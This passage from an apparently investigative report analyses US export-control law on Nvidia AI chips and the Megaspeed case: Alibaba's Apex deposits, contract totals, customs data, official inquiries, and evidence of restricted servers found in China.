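An introduction could still become part of a case about a later breach. Section 764.2 prohibits causing or aiding another person's breach, conspiring in one, or dealing in goods while knowing that a breach has happened or is about to. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded companies that they may not "self-blind", meaning avoid learning a fact so as to avoid needing a licence. But a charge of aiding a breach requires that one occurred, so prosecutors would have to begin with particular chips that went without a licence to China or, after November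 2023, to a Chinese-owned buyer elsewhere.

They would then have to connect Nvidia's staff to that shipment. For a criminal conviction, they would need to prove wilfulness, which in export cases means roughly that the defendants knew their conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines, and it doesn't have to prove intent to fine the company that made an unlicensed shipment. That makes a civil case far easier to bring against an exporter than against a person who only introduced the exporter to a customer.

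A salesperson's conduct after the controls began would matter much more than the meetings. Suppose someone introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, then approved a large order in 2024 knowing that the buyer intended to send the servers to Shanghai. The sale would be the offence, and the introduction would help show how well the salesperson knew the people involved. The introduction might equally help the defence, because a salesperson who had brought in Alibaba as a rental customer would have an innocent explanation for why a little-known Singapore company wanted so many chips.

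Prosecutors' smuggling cases have involved much more tangible conduct. In March 2026 they charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro over an estimated $2.5 billion in chips, and accused them of stocking warehouses with fake products to deceive American inspectors. In *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article in CyberScoop, the analyst Jack Burnham complains that the law focuses on goods leaving the country, which often leaves prosecutors little to charge except evading customs enforcement. He wants Congress to make sellers examine their customers more closely before shipping anything. Such a law would come much closer to covering the conduct alleged against Nvidia's sales staff, but it would apply only to future sales.

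Prosecutors generally have five years from an export offence to bring charges, and BIS has five years to begin a civil case. For anything that happened between January and August 2022, the period ends between January and August 2027. In 2024 Congress extended the limit for most sanctions violations to ten years but left the limit for export controls at five. For a conspiracy, the five years run from the last step that one of its members took to carry it out. If prosecutors could prove an agreement to smuggle chips that lasted into 2025, the case would not be too old just because the agreement began in 2022.

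### The same chips in Malaysia and in Shanghai

An invented example shows how the rules worked. In March 2024 a Singapore neocloud with no Chinese parent buys 128 servers containing 1,024 H100 chips from a supplier in California. The neocloud installs them in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and rents the whole cluster to Alibaba, whose engineers in Hangzhou use it to train a language model.

The supplier first checks whether the chips are restricted. An H100 is, because it performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The supplier then checks the destination, and Malaysia is not on the list of destinations that require a licence. The buyer passes the headquarters test because neither it nor its parent has its headquarters in China. If nothing suggests a weapons or intelligence purpose, the supplier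 can ship the servers without asking BIS. The rental needs no licence either, since the neocloud sends Alibaba no hardware. Everyone has complied with the rules, including a salesperson who introduced the two companies, even though all of them knew Alibaba was renting because it could not import the chips.

In November 2024 the neocloud unplugs the servers and ships them to Shanghai, where Alibaba goes on training the same model. The chips' score and user are unchanged, but the destination is now China. The servers were still subject to US export controls in Malaysia, so the neocloud needed a licence to send them on, and shipping them without one is a violation. BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence under its policy at the time. Alibaba's lawful lease in Johor gives it no right to the hardware in Shanghai, and if it knows how the servers got there, it also commits a violation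 by using them. The freight company is liable if it knew what it was carrying.

Whether the California supplier broke the law depends on what it knew in March. If it believed that the servers would stay in Johor and had no reason to think otherwise, it did nothing wrong. If a manager had seen a plan to move them to Shanghai, the original sale was unlawful even though the paperwork correctly named Malaysia. The salesperson who made the introduction is liable only if there is similar proof of what they knew. The five-year limit for bringing a case would run from the shipments in 2024, not from the first meeting.

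The neocloud could also break the rules without moving the servers. If it sold the cluster to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and left it running in Johor, the transfer would need a licence because the subsidiary has a Chinese parent. A similar problem could arise if Alibaba paid in advance, took the servers as security and claimed them when the neocloud failed to deliver, since Alibaba may lease the chips but would need a licence to own them.

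## Megaspeed's deals with Alibaba's Singapore unit, 2023 to 2025

Alibaba paid Megaspeed in advance and took equipment as security. The first known payment was in June 2024, and within a year the deposits in Megaspeed's internal records had grown from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions.

### A games company's Singapore subsidiary

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with ties to state-backed investors. 7Road split off the Singapore operation in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold the company that year to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands firm that Alice Huang controlled. Huang Le sold it that November to a Singapore shell company belonging to Singaporean businessman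 Tan Yong Pong. The shell company was evidently Swiftdata, which is still Megaspeed's parent.

Nvidia made Megaspeed a Cloud Partner four days after the November sale. That is very little time to vet a new owner, so Nvidia had presumably been considering the application while Alice Huang still owned the company.

On paper, Huang gave up her position at about the same time as her shares. The New York Times found that Megaspeed listed her as managing director for its first eight months and then removed her. But she was still chief executive when US officials interviewed her in June 2025, so the filings don't reliably show who ran the business. Megaspeed's sole director, Tan Yong Pong, had started his first two companies in 1996, and most of his later ones no longer exist. When The Straits Times visited his address in Singapore, a family member said he did not live there and was believed to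 be in China.

Whether Tan Yong Pong was Megaspeed's real owner mattered under the headquarters test of November 2023. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and is owned and operated entirely outside China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that the ownership claims were among several warning signs that should have made Nvidia's executives hesitate.

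Alibaba set up Apex in July 2023, four months before the headquarters test took effect. Apex's immediate parent, Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, are both Cayman Islands companies, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The Cayman registrations did not exempt Apex from the test, because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

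### The first $474 million

Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. At the prices in its later contracts, that would have bought about 23 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips.

In January 2024 Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement. The contract does not specify its purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Alibaba used it to rent AI computing power, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Apex made an advance payment of up to nearly $474 million on 18 June 2024, and within a week Megaspeed had begun importing Nvidia chips. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026) reports that Bloomberg took the payment from Singapore corporate records and the imports from customs data.

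At about $244,000 a server, the full $474 million would have paid for about 1,900 H100 servers, or about 15,500 chips at the usual eight per server. That much equipment takes more than a week to order and receive, so Megaspeed had probably placed its first orders earlier, and the supplier may have been waiting for the money before shipping. This fits the explanation from the person close to Alibaba, who called the payment the kind of deposit neoclouds normally require before they buy chips.

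Most of the equipment seems to have gone through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. It reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and uses them in data centres it rents (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

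Accounts differ on what Apex received as security. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix. The corporate records that Cheong and Liang obtained describe a pledge, also dated 18 June 2024, in which Speedmatrix itself put up specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. Apex may have received both. Speedmatrix's pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

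Alibaba would have had difficulty using either form of security. Apex would have needed a licence to take the servers. If it took the shares instead, Speedmatrix would have come under a Chinese parent and needed a licence for any further restricted chips. The safest option for Apex would probably have been to have the servers sold to a buyer without a Chinese parent and take the proceeds.

In May 2026 Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, which is a reason to treat its wording with care. But its account of the flow of money largely agrees with that of the person close to Alibaba. Both say that Apex paid first and Megaspeed then bought chips. They disagree about whether Megaspeed was an independent supplier with one very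 large customer or a buyer acting for Alibaba.

Megaspeed's records contain some evidence of an ordinary rental business. They include monthly computing-service agreements from late 2024, worth about $14 million to $16 million each, and a $50 million deposit refund. If there was one agreement a month, the June payment equaled more than two and a half years of rent. That is a large deposit by CoreWeave's standards, though Megaspeed was a newcomer with almost no money of its own.

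### The 110 contract approvals

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The main article, carried by AsiaOne, described them as contracts for Nvidia hardware. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026), an accompanying list of the biggest entries, shows that they also cover deposits, building leases, loans and transfers between Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

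The largest entries concern Apex. Two from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement that runs until March 2028. A supplementary agreement for $1.1 billion adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. One H100 provides roughly a petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations a second, on 16-bit numbers, so Alibaba was due the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s under this supplement.

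Apex's other entries include a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 modules, an Indonesian project with 625 systems for about $340 million, and $110 million in additional deposits. Together with the three largest, they come to about $5.6 billion.

Megaspeed also needed data-centre space. In May 2025 it recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with the Malaysian company YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity, which required a $300 million bank guarantee. In August 2025 it recorded a proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology for another 100 megawatts in 2026. Three smaller Malaysian leases add $241 million. The YTL lease would run about four years longer than Alibaba's agreement, leaving Megaspeed with a large bill if Alibaba, its biggest customer, did not renew.

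The listed equipment purchases come to about $2.6 billion, a fifth of the $13.3 billion headline total. The published list covers about $10.5 billion of that total, but even if the rest were all equipment purchases, purchases would still make up less than half.

The total almost certainly counts some servers more than once. Megaspeed recorded buying 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and Apex's $445 million agreement covers 2,248 modules. Most likely, Megaspeed bought the servers and committed them to Alibaba, and the total includes both contracts. A further $344 million is from agreements between Megaspeed companies, which brought the group no money.

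The records do not identify the end users of the computing power or show whether Chinese companies used it remotely. They contain no evidence that hardware reached China. Reuters could not determine which contracts the parties carried out, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some contracts might have required. A missing licence would not by itself be incriminating, since the sale may not have needed one. The lack of proof of delivery is a bigger gap, because an approval shows only what Megaspeed's managers agreed to do.

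### How many chips the deposits could buy

The two deposits of March 2025 were almost the same per unit, at $3.447 million for each of the 615 modules and $3.455 million for each of the 440 systems. Megaspeed apparently used one rate for both, which suggests that "module" and "system" meant the same product. The matching rates also suggest that the two entries were the same kind of payment, although AsiaOne calls the $1.52 billion an order and The Straits Times calls it a deposit.

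A $3.45 million unit cannot be an ordinary server, because with eight chips it would cost more than $430,000 a chip. Megaspeed's eight-chip H100 and H200 servers cost about $244,000 each, or roughly $30,000 a chip.

The price is consistent with that of a rack, a cabinet in which Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell chips so that they work almost as one machine. In July 2025 Megaspeed recorded an order for 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, for $804 million, or $3.23 million each. Additional components cost $136 million, which raises the price to about $3.78 million per module. The deposits fall between these two figures.

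Another deal in Malaysia had a higher price per unit but the same number of chips in each. ByteDance arranged to use 500 Blackwell units containing 36,000 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is 72 chips and about $5 million per unit. The higher price may include networking and other equipment, or a larger profit for the intermediaries.

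The $1.1 billion supplement was for 44,820 petaflops of computing power. Divided among the 249 GB300 modules, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, which is Nvidia's rating for a 72-chip GB300 rack doing standard 16-bit calculations. The modules were therefore very likely full racks, with 17,928 chips in total, and Megaspeed very likely ordered them to fulfil the supplement for Alibaba.

If the units in the March 2025 deposits were also 72-chip racks, the 615 would hold 44,280 chips and the 440 would hold 31,680, or about 76,000 in total. This estimate is inferred from prices because the published entries don't list the number of chips. It also assumes that the deposits were for different racks. Both entries amended the same agreement in the same month, so one may have replaced the other, which would make the total about 44,000 or 32,000.

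"Module" does not always mean a rack in these records. Apex's 2,248 modules cost less than $200,000 each under its agreement, and the 625 Indonesian systems cost about $544,000 each. Those prices suggest individual servers, so multiplying every unit by 72 would greatly exaggerate Megaspeed's holdings.

Customs data make the higher estimate plausible. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 Nvidia chips entering Malaysia and Indonesia for Megaspeed by November 2025, more than half of them Blackwell models, which means at least 68,000. The timing also fits, because Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator, starting soon after Alibaba's March deposits. But Megaspeed had another reason to hurry, since companies were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May.

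If the units were racks, Alibaba's deposits were enough to pay for nearly all the hardware. Each deposit was more than the basic price of one of the GB300 racks that Megaspeed ordered four months later, and about 91 per cent of the price with components. Megaspeed would still own the racks and owe Alibaba the money, so the arrangement could be a genuine lease, but Alibaba would have carried most of the financial risk of buying chips that it could not legally buy itself.

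### The orders from Aivres

Megaspeed recorded its largest equipment purchases with Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. Inspur is one of China's largest server makers, and Washington blacklisted it in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. The orders that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres were:

| Equipment | Recorded price | Price per unit |
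|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million, plus $136 million for components | $3.23 million, or $3.78 million with components |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | About $245,000 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | About $243,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | About $244,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | About $199 million | About $243,000 |

The four server orders cover 6,516 machines, which would hold about 52,000 chips. Together with at least 68,000 Blackwell chips, that is fairly close to Bloomberg's customs total of 136,000.

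The published entries do not include a purchase that matches the 1,055 units in Alibaba's March 2025 deposits. At the GB300 price, that many racks would have cost about $3.4 billion, far more than any purchase on the list. Megaspeed may have bought them from another supplier under contracts outside these records, spread them over many smaller purchases, or never bought some of them. The records do show that it was preparing to install racks. In April 2025, its Thai subsidiary agreed to buy $22 million of other companies' components for 85 racks of GB200 servers, an earlier Blackwell product, at a Bangkok data centre.

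Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers instead of directly to the companies that use them, as Tom's Hardware explains. Inspur's blacklisting did not by itself prevent Aivres from buying chips inside the United States, because a sale within the country is not an export. But selling through server makers makes it harder to know who the final buyer is, since Nvidia's immediate customer is the server maker.

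Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to US authorities cited by Liang. A month later Megaspeed recorded its $804 million order with Aivres for GB300 racks, which are among the most powerful products Nvidia makes. If Aivres delivered the racks, Megaspeed got around Nvidia's ban by buying from a middleman. If not, the order may be one of the contracts that were never fulfilled, along with the $1.1 billion supplement that apparently depended on it.

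Nvidia told Reuters that it was cooperating with congressional investigations and had responded to Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed. It said its policy is to strictly follow the government's lists of sanctioned companies and prohibited users. It also said it had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company. The reply does not make clear whether Nvidia supplied the chips in Megaspeed's earlier Aivres orders, or whether anyone at Nvidia knew about the July 2025 order. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to Reuters.

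Megaspeed's Singapore company also signed a smaller supplement, worth $42 million, for 166 units with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Nvidia designed the H800 for China and could sell it there until a new US export rule in the autumn of 2023. The choice of chip may not mean that the units were intended for China, because the rule left sellers with surplus H800s that they could no longer send there without a licence, and a Singapore company would have been an obvious buyer.

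### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put the size of Megaspeed's business at anywhere from $2 billion to more than $13 billion, mostly because the figures count different things.

| Amount | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | The New York Times, October 2025 | Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware, based on trade records |
| About $4.2 billion | Reuters, November 2026 | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies |
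| At least $4.6 billion | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and Indonesia |
| At least $7.5 billion | The Information, November 2026 | Shipments of Nvidia chips that the ties between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang helped bring about |
| About $13.3 billion | Reuters, December 2026 | The value of 110 contract approvals, including deposits, leases, loans and overlapping deals |

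The figures from The New York Times and Bloomberg measure much the same thing. The Times used records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company. Bloomberg, publishing two months later, used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. Both totals are probably incomplete, because such databases miss shipments and importers do not always describe goods consistently. C4ADS also gives $4.6 billion, for 2022 to 2025, but it credits earlier press reports for its description of Megaspeed, so its figure may not be an independent estimate.

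Bloomberg's figure is the best available guide to how much hardware Megaspeed received in Southeast Asia, because it is based on goods that crossed a border. It works out at about $34,000 a chip, a believable average for a mix of H100s, H200s and Blackwell models. The $4.6 billion of imports was about 800 times Megaspeed's $5.7 million in cash, although Thairath Online writes that it was many thousands of times as much.

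The Information's total of at least $7.5 billion is broader. It counts chips whose shipment the relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang "facilitated", and the headline describes them as sales to China. That could include chips that went to Century Litong, the Shanghai company with links to Alice Huang's family, and hardware in countries outside Bloomberg's customs data. Thailand alone would not account for the $2.9 billion gap, because the 85 racks planned for Bangkok would add only about $300 million at the rate of Alibaba's deposits. Unlike an import total, The Information's total also depends on a judgement about which sales would have happened without the relationship.

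Radar Digital warns against adding Alibaba's advance payments to Megaspeed's hardware imports, because the payments were for services and the imports were equipment. Adding them would also count some money twice, first when Alibaba paid Megaspeed and again when Megaspeed spent it on chips.

The June 2024 payment, the two deposits of March 2025 and the $110 million in additional deposits total $4.22 billion, almost exactly the amount that a single source gave Reuters for all of Apex's advance payments. The match may be a coincidence, because that source included payments to companies other than Megaspeed. If Apex paid all four sums in full, Alibaba gave Megaspeed enough to cover about nine-tenths of the $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported, according to customs records.

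## The search for evidence that chips reached China, 2024 to 2026

Customs records show Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars arriving in Southeast Asia for Megaspeed. US officials have been trying since 2024 to find out whether all of it stayed there.

### The American and Singaporean inquiries

The fullest official account is a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity, which it has not described, while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. They needed the records of indirect sales because Megaspeed bought much of its equipment from server makers such as Aivres.

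In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The inspection was an end-use check, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as declared. The two departments did not disclose what the agents found. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests that the check took place in Singapore. If it did, the agents could have seen only a small part of Megaspeed's hardware, because most of its known imports had gone to Malaysia.

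Singapore's police told The New York Times in October 2025 that they were also investigating whether Megaspeed had broken domestic law. Singapore does not prosecute breaches of American export rules as such, but lying to a supplier about who will use a server can be fraud there. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with this kind of fraud in a separate case involving servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips.

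Press reports had described a less orderly handover between the departments than their joint statement did. Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the pause came after Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacted investigators in August 2025, according to 吳's summary in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (2026). The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports, but their statement mentions neither Teter nor a pause. Both versions could be partly right, since regulators often stand aside when prosecutors take over a case, and Teter may have contacted investigators at about that time.

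Teter gave House investigators his own account on 2 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, describes a 2025 meeting at which Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed Singapore's investigation of her with Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to enforcement officials. The officials said it would be "highly unusual" to tell him about an open investigation.

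On this account, Teter, the top lawyer of a company holding relevant sales records, spoke privately with the person under investigation before he called the investigators. He asked the officials for information and they refused, which does not establish that he slowed anything down. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility".

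### When and why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed

Nvidia describes its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed as voluntary. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told the Financial Times that Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 even though the government had neither put it on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it. That may be accurate, but federal investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records only a month earlier, so Nvidia already knew that the government had concerns about this customer.

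Teter testified that he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, four months after the date in the government's and Nvidia's statements. Nvidia may have put Megaspeed on a list in June and ordered a broader block in October, perhaps adding the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, but that is a guess.

Megaspeed's $804 million order with Aivres dates from July 2025, so if the block began only in October, the order could not have been a way around it. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers about the block, in which case it would have stopped very little.

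Jensen Huang's account of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed changed within two days. On 1 December he told House investigators that he did not recall or know the reason, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's checks on shipments at data centres, where servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation. He said Nvidia eventually "got the impression they didn’t want us to look" inside every box, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He may have prepared better for the second session, or asked Teter in between.

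Some members of Congress have begun to ask what the government told Nvidia. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to request a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had issued since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. A formal warning in 2024 would make Nvidia's later sales much harder to defend. If officials suspected Megaspeed for a year but let Nvidia keep supplying it, they also need to explain why.

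### What customs records and site visits can prove

Bloomberg's count of about 136,000 chips, taken from customs data, is good evidence of what entered Malaysia and Indonesia for Megaspeed, but it cannot show where the chips went next. A smuggler re-exporting a server would have good reason to mislabel it on the customs form, so the lack of a matching export record doesn't prove that the server stayed.

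Investigators could compare the number of chips that arrived with the number in the data centres, but a shortfall would not prove that the missing chips had gone to China. At typical power ratings, 136,000 chips in the mix that Megaspeed seems to have bought would need roughly 190 megawatts. The largest Malaysian lease in its published contract records was for 96 megawatts, and another 100 megawatts were only proposed for 2026. Unless it had a good deal of space elsewhere, Megaspeed could not have switched on everything it had imported by late 2025, and would have had many unopened servers in storage even if it had diverted none.

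That makes Jensen Huang's story about the boxes plausible, but it also makes the refusal to open some of them more serious. An inspector can read the serial number on a running server but can't tell what is inside a sealed box. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and may have had an innocent reason to refuse, such as a customer's demand for confidentiality. Even so, the inspections could not establish that all the chips were there, which was their purpose.

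House investigators also asked Teter about up to 50 Blackwell chips that Nvidia could not locate. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have considered this a sign of smuggling. The committee's summary doesn't identify the customer. If it was Megaspeed, 50 chips would be less than 0.1 per cent of its Blackwell imports, and carelessness in a warehouse could explain an error of that size. But 50 chips would also fill about six servers, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and are hard to lose.

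### The servers in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia

The best public evidence of restricted chips inside China comes from loan documents. Chinese companies that borrow against their equipment register it as collateral, and the filings can list individual machines. The records that Reuters found had not shown which chips the servers contained.

The New York Times got further by using serial numbers. Its reporters went through hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank, in which the borrowers described their machines as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" without mentioning Nvidia. To identify the processors, the reporters looked up the serial numbers on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro of California and Gigabyte of Taiwan. They found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family, according to the version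 of the investigation published in The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell chips.

Two of the companies, Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, were data-centre operators that received the H100 and H200 machines. Kang Wei, who appears to be Alice Huang's husband, was chairman of Wuhu Century Longteng until 2024.

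The legal position depends on the chip. The licence requirement of August 2022 covered the H100 before its release, so suppliers have never been able to ship one to China without a licence. The United States has not authorised Blackwell exports to China either. The H200 is less clear, because President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it there. Many of the filings predate that decision, and H200s in China by then are as hard to explain as H100s. For later filings, someone would need to check whether the seller had a licence.

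Serial numbers make this evidence much stronger than a seller's claim or a photograph of a box. But a filing only records what a borrower told a lender, and a dishonest borrower could copy the serial number of a machine it did not own. The maker's website gives the server's configuration but not its route to China. Super Micro said it did no business with the companies, and Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into them. Both replies are consistent with a middleman having bought the servers elsewhere and sent them on.

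Bloomberg had already used the same kind of evidence. In mid-November it reported that a network of Chinese companies around Alice Huang had obtained smuggled Nvidia chips (Moon, 2026, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*). Two weeks later it identified a GB300 rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai (The Business Times, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*). A company called Shuoyao had offered equipment including the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in a November 2026 filing, according to a Ukrainian translation of the story (Сизов, 2026, *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан*).

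Megaspeed's price for a GB300 rack in 2025 was less than $4 million with components, so $14 million is far too much to lend against one rack at that price. Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment. Restricted hardware may also be worth much more inside China than outside.

The evidence about a second company at the site is weaker. Shanghai Kezhan, which has a parent company in Tokyo, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Bloomberg's report cites Kezhan's description of the server but gives no serial number to check it against.

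Reuters, Bloomberg and The New York Times all investigated companies in the same circle, so adding their totals together could count some servers more than once. The New York Times counted nearly 400 servers. If each had eight chips, they contained about 3,200 chips, little more than 2 per cent of the number Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia. The true number in China could be far higher, because a company that pays cash has no need to register collateral.

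### Whether the servers came from Megaspeed, or went to Alibaba

These filings connect restricted chips to companies in China, and corporate records connect those companies to Alice Huang or her relatives. Huang also ran Megaspeed, which makes it an obvious suspect, but none of the filings shows that Megaspeed supplied the servers. A family with several computing businesses could have bought them in several ways.

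The manufacturers of the identified machines don't match Megaspeed's recorded purchases very well. Super Micro and Gigabyte built the machines that The New York Times identified, and Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to Gigabyte, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Megaspeed's largest recorded purchases came from Aivres. Megaspeed may also have bought from Super Micro and Gigabyte, since the published contracts don't account for all its imports. But if servers were moved from Megaspeed's data centres to Shanghai, some of them would probably be Aivres machines.

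Shuoyao provides a more direct connection. It acknowledged ties with Megaspeed but called them "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", which could mean anything from renting computing time to buying servers.

Prosecutors, unlike reporters, can test the connection by demanding sales records. A manufacturer knows which customer bought each serial number, and investigators can demand the invoice for that sale and each later one until they trace the server to China or lose track of it. Finding a single server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and a Chinese company later pledged to a bank as collateral would be better evidence than all the purchase totals.

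No published filing identifies Alibaba as a recipient of diverted hardware. The evidence about Alibaba concerns its payments to Megaspeed and its use of chips in Southeast Asia, which the rules generally allowed. Alibaba could have been an ordinary tenant in Malaysia even if Alice Huang's other companies were receiving smuggled servers in Shanghai. Alibaba's position would be different if it had known of the smuggling or if some of the diverted machines had been servers it was paying for, but no public evidence establishes either.

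Teter's testimony did mention Alibaba in connection with negotiations over licensed direct sales. He said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 exports to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba, which suggested edits, and then presented the companies' position on a call with US officials. He also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee described as reported front companies. The summary does not name Alibaba as one of the companies that made this request. When investigators raised reports that the intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. That is an odd position for a compliance chief, since a licence to supply one Chinese company does not cover a military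 laboratory.

### What Clayton and Jensen Huang said

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told CNN on 22 November that everyone wanted Nvidia's best chips and that China had found channels for getting them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief seemingly confirms China accessed restricted America-made AI chips* (2026) took this to mean that China had obtained restricted chips unlawfully. But Мулько (2026) reports in *Клейтон допустил, что Китай получил передовые чипы Nvidia* that he also urged people to gather the facts before judging the Nvidia affair.

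Clayton's acknowledgement carries some weight because he presumably had access to intelligence that the public has not seen. But he gave no quantity and did not say that Megaspeed was one of the channels. By then US prosecutors had brought several smuggling cases unrelated to Megaspeed, so he could have made the same remark without any evidence against the company.

In May 2025, the same month Commerce asked for Nvidia's sales records, Jensen Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and suggested that Nvidia's largest systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms and is about the size of a very large refrigerator. The rack in Shanghai suggests that size was less of an obstacle than he thought, since a smuggler with a freight company can ship one as cargo.

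Under oath on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang told House investigators that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Republicans and Democrats on the committee agreed that he had changed his position. Meeks said Jensen Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had gone to China.

He was plainer in the Senate two days later, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's chips pass through several companies before reaching a data centre, and said the diversion happened among "our customers’ customers’ customer". He again denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips.

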